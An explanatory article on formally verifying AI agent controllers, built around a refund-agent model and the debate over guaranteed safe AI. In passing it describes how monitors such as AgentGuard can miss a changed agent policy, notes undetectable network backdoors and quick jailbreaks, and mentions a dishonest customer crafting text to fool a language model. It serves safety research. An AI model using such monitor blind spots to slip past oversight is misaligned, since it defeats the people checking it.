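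In their own case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road while a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison fair, they leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 meters. On the original run, $\rho$ was 0.73 and $\sigma$ was only 0.18, which was too low to draw a conclusion. They then generated similar collisions with a different road surface, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck, and added these to the analysis five at a time. With 21 runs in total, $\rho$ averaged 0.84 and $\sigma$ reached 0.50, so the method found evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

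They also compared this car's policy with two others in the same scenario. One had a final $\rho$ of 0.14, which is clear evidence against intention. The other settled at about 0.53, and the case was still undecided after 100 runs, so the verdict depends on the investigator's thresholds.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that Simari and Parsons's mapping from intentions to policies holds only for optimal policies. Their own method also works for suboptimal agents, but it needs both an accurate model of the environment and the agent's policy over that model's states. For a neural network, someone first has to work out what it would choose in the relevant states, which is hard for a language-model agent because of its long transcripts.

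## What does a proof about the model show about the deployed agent?

A verdict on whether a car meant to hit a pedestrian depends on an accurate model of the road, and every proof about a controller has a similar condition. A model checker proves a statement about a mathematical model. To draw a conclusion about the agent that is handling customers' money, the shop needs five premises:

1. In the model, the controller has the property.
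2. The model includes everything the real environment can do, with the right probabilities wherever the proof uses them.
3. The state that the controller reads is the true state.
4. The deployed controller is the one that the checker examined.
5. The property means what the shop intended.

If all five are true, the agent behaves as the shop wanted. If any is false, the agent may still behave well, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

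### The proof itself

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs about large networks are infeasible. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Many proofs also treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a network that should pay only when a score is at most 0.3 might refuse to pay in a case where it was proved to pay.

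This objection applies to methods that analyze a network's weights. A checker that builds the induced Markov chain avoids it by recording the choices the running controller actually makes, including any effects of rounding. For tables, rule lists and small networks, the first premise is usually the easiest of the five to establish.

### An outage that the model leaves out

In the refund table, a customer answers each check with probability 0.9, so the policy "check until answered, then pay" is certain to finish eventually. If the agent has a day for each case and can check twenty times, the probability that the customer answers none of the checks is $10^{-20}$. But if the checking service is down all day in 1% of cases, the agent can't finish those cases and completes at most 99% of its work.

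The table may still look right. Suppose customers answer ten checks out of eleven when the service is up. Then first checks succeed with probability $0.99 \times 10/11 = 0.9$, as in the table. The error appears only after a silence, because each silence makes an outage more likely.

| Check | Chance of an answer in the table | Real chance, if all earlier checks went unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% |
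| Second | 90% | 82% |
| Third | 90% | 41% |
| Fourth | 90% | 6% |

After three silences, the service is down with probability 93%. An engineer who tested the table only on first checks would find nothing wrong with it.

Some results still hold despite the outage. The three-check plan still ends in R or E after at most four actions, though it escalates 1.07% of cases instead of 0.1%. Neither controller ever pays from U. These two guarantees depend only on the list of possible outcomes, so wrong probabilities don't affect them. They can fail if the list omits an outcome, for example if the service sometimes reports a confirmation that no customer sent.

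### How small errors add up

Errors in a model add up over a run in the same way as disagreements between a network and its copy. Let $e$ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all actions and all histories. If the model and the real environment run side by side with the same controller, we can pair up the random outcomes so that, while the two runs agree, their next states differ with probability at most $e$. The runs therefore stay together for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. If they stay together, any event $E$ within those steps happens in both or in neither. Hence

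$$|P_{\text{real}}(E) - P_{\text{model}}(E)| \;\le\; 1 - (1-e)^H \;\le\; He.$$

With $e = 0.001$, the probability of an outcome can change by at most 0.4 percentage points over 4 steps and 10 points over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound $He$ reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change, and the same is true if there is no time limit. To guarantee a change of at most one point over 1,000 steps, $e$ has to be at most 0.00001.

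The bound is often loose. If customers answer 88% of checks instead of the 90% assumed in the model, $e = 0.02$ and the bound for the three-check plan is 8 percentage points, but the escalation rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.17%. Errors come close to the bound when each one causes an irreversible failure. If every payment from C is safe in the model but one in a thousand actually goes astray, the probability of at least one mistake in 100 payments is 9.5%.

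*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-sided version. If a policy provably meets a requirement for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the policy meets the requirement in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Finding $\epsilon$ is difficult. In the outage example, the table is exact for the first check but wrong by 84 points for the fourth.

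### Robust models and their price

A modeler who doesn't know a probability can give a range for it. An MDP with such ranges is called an interval MDP. A robust MDP is more general, and gives each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states. To find a guaranteed probability of success, the checker assumes the worst distribution at every step:

$$x_s = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

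If customers answer each check with probability between 0.8 and 0.95, the three-check plan reaches R with probability at least $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$. The bound holds even if the answer probability changes from one check to the next, as long as it stays in that range.

A narrow range requires a lot of data. With a hundred recorded checks, the answer rate can be estimated to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, and with ten thousand, to within 0.6. The range goes out of date if customers change their habits.

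The robust calculation can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the shop wants to know the probability that a customer ignores the first check and answers the second. If the answer rate is a fixed number between 0.8 and 0.95, this probability is at most $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The robust calculation gives $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$, because it can use a rate of 0.8 for the first check and 0.95 for the second. Requiring one fixed rate removes this overestimate but can make the calculation much harder.

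Wide ranges can also make the guarantee useless. In the outage example, the real chance of an answer falls towards zero as silences accumulate, so the range for U has to start at 0. The robust calculation then correctly finds that "check until answered" might never finish, but it also gives the three-check plan a guaranteed probability of 0 for reaching R, when the real figure is 98.9%. It is better to add the missing fact, whether the service is down, to the state. If the service is down in at most 2% of cases, and customers otherwise answer ten checks in eleven, the plan reaches R with probability at least 97.9%.

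### Misread states

Suppose the shop's database marks one unconfirmed case in 200 as confirmed. The agent pays these cases, and 5% of the payments go to the wrong account, so one unconfirmed case in 4,000 leads to a wrong payment. The checker computed zero under the assumption that the agent sees the true state.

A verifier can allow for misreadings by numerical sensors, because the input region in a step-wise check can cover sensor noise and, as Marzari and colleagues note, errors in estimating the state. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no field, because a region that covered both values would require the agent to act the same way in U and C, which no useful refund agent does.

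The modeler can instead treat each combination of true state and database entry as a separate state. The checker then computes the one-in-4,000 figure itself, but someone has to estimate how often the field is wrong. If a language model fills in the field by reading customers' replies, a dishonest customer can write a reply designed to look like a confirmation, and past error rates won't predict how often that succeeds.

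A second, independent reader would help. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most $1/n$, they fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. Adding a program that compared account numbers might reduce the false confirmations from one in 200 to one in 40,000. Two language models would probably do worse, since an ambiguous reply that misleads one may also mislead the other.

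### Controllers that keep changing

A proof covers only the controller that the checker examined, and learning soon changes that controller. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, proposes that engineers verify the agent's plan before deployment and that the agent verify it again after every change it makes while working. If a check fails, the agent would repair the plan or choose a different change.

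Each plan is a finite-state machine that represents the set of action sequences it allows. A plan has a property if every allowed sequence has it, so a change that only removes sequences can't break the property. Suppose the refund agent may check or escalate in U. If it learns never to escalate before the third silence, it still never pays from U, and nobody has to verify this again. If it learns to pay after the third silence, it has added a sequence, which may be unsafe. Removing options can still leave the agent stuck. If it drops both "pay" and "escalate" in C, it has nothing left to do there, so a requirement that every case must end needs a test for dead ends.

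Gordon proves that some learning steps always preserve certain classes of properties, and gives counterexamples for others. For steps without such a guarantee, Gordon provides algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. In tests, one of these algorithms was up to half a billion times as fast as reverifying the whole plan.

Several agents that learn separately are harder to check. In Gordon's example, one rover collects samples on a planet, a second carries them, and a lander transmits data to Earth. Their plans have two, two and three states, so the combined plan has up to 12. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If one rover changes its plan, some agent has to rebuild and check the combined plan, because the change may affect how all three work together.

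These methods work only if developers can see which sequences a change adds or removes. A training step on a neural network alters many weights at once, and nobody can read its effect on behavior from the new weights. Developers can instead let the agent learn only within a sound permissive strategy or behind a shield, where every choice it could learn is already safe. They can also recheck everything when that takes little computation, as Arya and colleagues' manager does with its stored rule lists before every run.

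A developer can also keep relearning a model of the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behavior while the agent runs and uses it to check the probabilities of events. After the agent is updated, the learned model takes time to reflect the change. Suppose the monitor's records hold 980 unconfirmed cases from the old refund agent, which never paid them, and 20 from the new one, which paid half. If the monitor pools these records, it estimates a 1% chance of payment, when the real chance is now 50%.

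Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a further option, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier has to prove only that for the next couple of steps the backup could still return the system to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. For the refund agent, the backup could be escalation, which is possible from U and C but not from W. The shop could then replace the language model every night without a new proof, as long as the backup and the model of the next few steps stay correct.

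Even without an update, an agent may answer the same prompt differently when the server is busy. A checker that recorded one reply per prompt may therefore have examined a controller that no longer matches the deployed agent.

### Does the formula mean what the shop meant?

A correct proof can still be about the wrong property. On Frozen Lake, for example, the property was staying out of the water, and the language model satisfied it by never leaving the top row. People wrote that property. Using a language model to translate the shop's instructions into a formal language may introduce further errors.

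*Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the field's bottleneck, citing a finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL were semantically correct. The figures come from *Planetarium*, in which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models a description of a planning problem and asked for a file listing the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The problems came from three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

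Zuo and colleagues' software checks a file by turning it into a graph of objects and facts, adding every fact that must hold whenever the goal does, and comparing the result with the graph of a reference file. This is much stricter than checking whether a planner can solve the problem. If a model omits one of the balls, a planner still finds a plan, but the plan leaves that ball behind. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, software could read 96.1% and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. Google's Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2% after training on the task. Some errors were in format. The models often declared object types in domains that don't use them, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this.

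Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones do far better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave each model about 60 problems per run and up to three attempts at each. After every failed attempt, the model received error reports from a planner and other tools, and comments from a language model acting as a critic. The ranges in the table cover runs with and without a worked example in the prompt.

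| Model | *Planetarium* problems, correct | Problems with numbers or durations, accepted by all checks | Problems with numbers or durations, same as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The improvement comes mostly from the models, since GPT-5.5 got 93% to 97% of the *Planetarium* problems right on its first attempt. So 24.8% to 34.2% is no longer a fair estimate for simple planning problems.

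The accuracies in the last column are much lower, but they come from a stricter test. A file must have the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimize as the reference, though the objects' names may differ. A file can fail this test even if it is correct. On the *Planetarium* problems, where a test of meaning was available, Claude Opus 4.7 without a worked example matched the reference in only 77% of cases, although all its files were correct. The true accuracy on problems with numbers or durations is therefore unknown, but higher than the last column shows.

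The checks that don't need a reference are not a reliable substitute. Rosa and colleagues tested the critic, which was GPT-4.1 mini, by examining 24 outputs by hand. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the seventeen faithful ones. In all these experiments, people also supplied the file that defines the actions and their effects, so the results don't show how well a language model would write the refund table itself.

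A request may also have no translation. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informally worded goals, mostly from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response was to report this. Six models from 2025 each responded correctly to between 92% and 96% of the goals. Between them, they wrote a formal goal for an inexpressible request 18 times and wrongly refused an expressible one 9 times. For verification, an unwarranted formula is worse than an unwarranted refusal. If the shop asks its agent to "treat customers considerately" and the translator returns "reach R", a checker may prove the formula, and the shop will believe its request has been met.

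People can catch such errors only if they understand the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that this is hard without training in formal methods. Take the instruction "check with the customer before paying". A natural translation is "no payment until a check", but in standard temporal logic this formula also requires that a check eventually happen, so an agent that escalates at once instead of checking violates it. An agent that checks, gets no answer and pays anyway satisfies it. The shop wanted the first agent to pass and the second to fail. The paper considers two aids for non-experts: a short explanation that links each part of the formula to part of the original sentence, and a picture of the formula as a timeline. A manager who saw the timeline "check, silence, pay" marked as acceptable would notice the mistake.

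### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The refund agent works in a small, closed setting. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for much more powerful AI systems as well. In their proposal, a world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer could even give a network a backdoor that is computationally infeasible to find without the trigger. Test results also become less reliable when the system's surroundings change in response to it. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues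 compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. A rule that payment software refuses every unconfirmed case comes close to this level, since it doesn't depend on how customers behave.

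Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody has one for a machine in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but the result covered only bugs in the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

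Dickson doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to simulate its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting conditions, which are missing. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain.

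A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. Proving this requires no model of the human body. But the narrower claim is easier to prove partly because it covers less, and it gives no protection against other dangerous sequences.

Ammann adds that a model needs to be sound but not exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees, without giving a precise value, is sound if the temperature always stays below 50. Such a model doesn't need complete data on the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way, by giving a set of possible behaviors and having the verifier check every one.

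A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. This is the robust MDP's problem on a larger scale. If the set leaves out how people respond to a manipulative message, the proof doesn't cover manipulation, but if it includes everything a person might do, almost no conversation can be proved safe. For the refund agent, a set that includes every possible customer also includes one who confirms a wrong account number.

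Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather people studied the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a model good enough for one successful plan is all a dangerous system needs, and a verifier's model has to cover every plan the system might try.

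Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot can beat some human players. The example shows that simple models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee, because the approximation has no proven error bound. To deal with model error, Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup controller when observations depart from the model.

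When a proof depends on a model, a monitor can test whether the model is accurate. Another commenter considers monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. According to the refund table, the chance that three customers in a row each ignore three checks is one in a billion, so if that happens the shop should suspect an outage and escalate its open cases. A monitor can't help if the first sign of a faulty model is the harm itself, or if nobody reports the harm.

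By 2026, verification had advanced most where the modeled system is itself software. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that DafnyPro, which uses a language model to write program proofs, completes 86% of a standard benchmark. AgentProof checks diagrams of agent workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed its test for a required human approval step. The survey found no system that combined sound proofs with realistic scale, a faithful specification and no loss of usefulness. The verified systems it covers handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long software engineering task may take hundreds.
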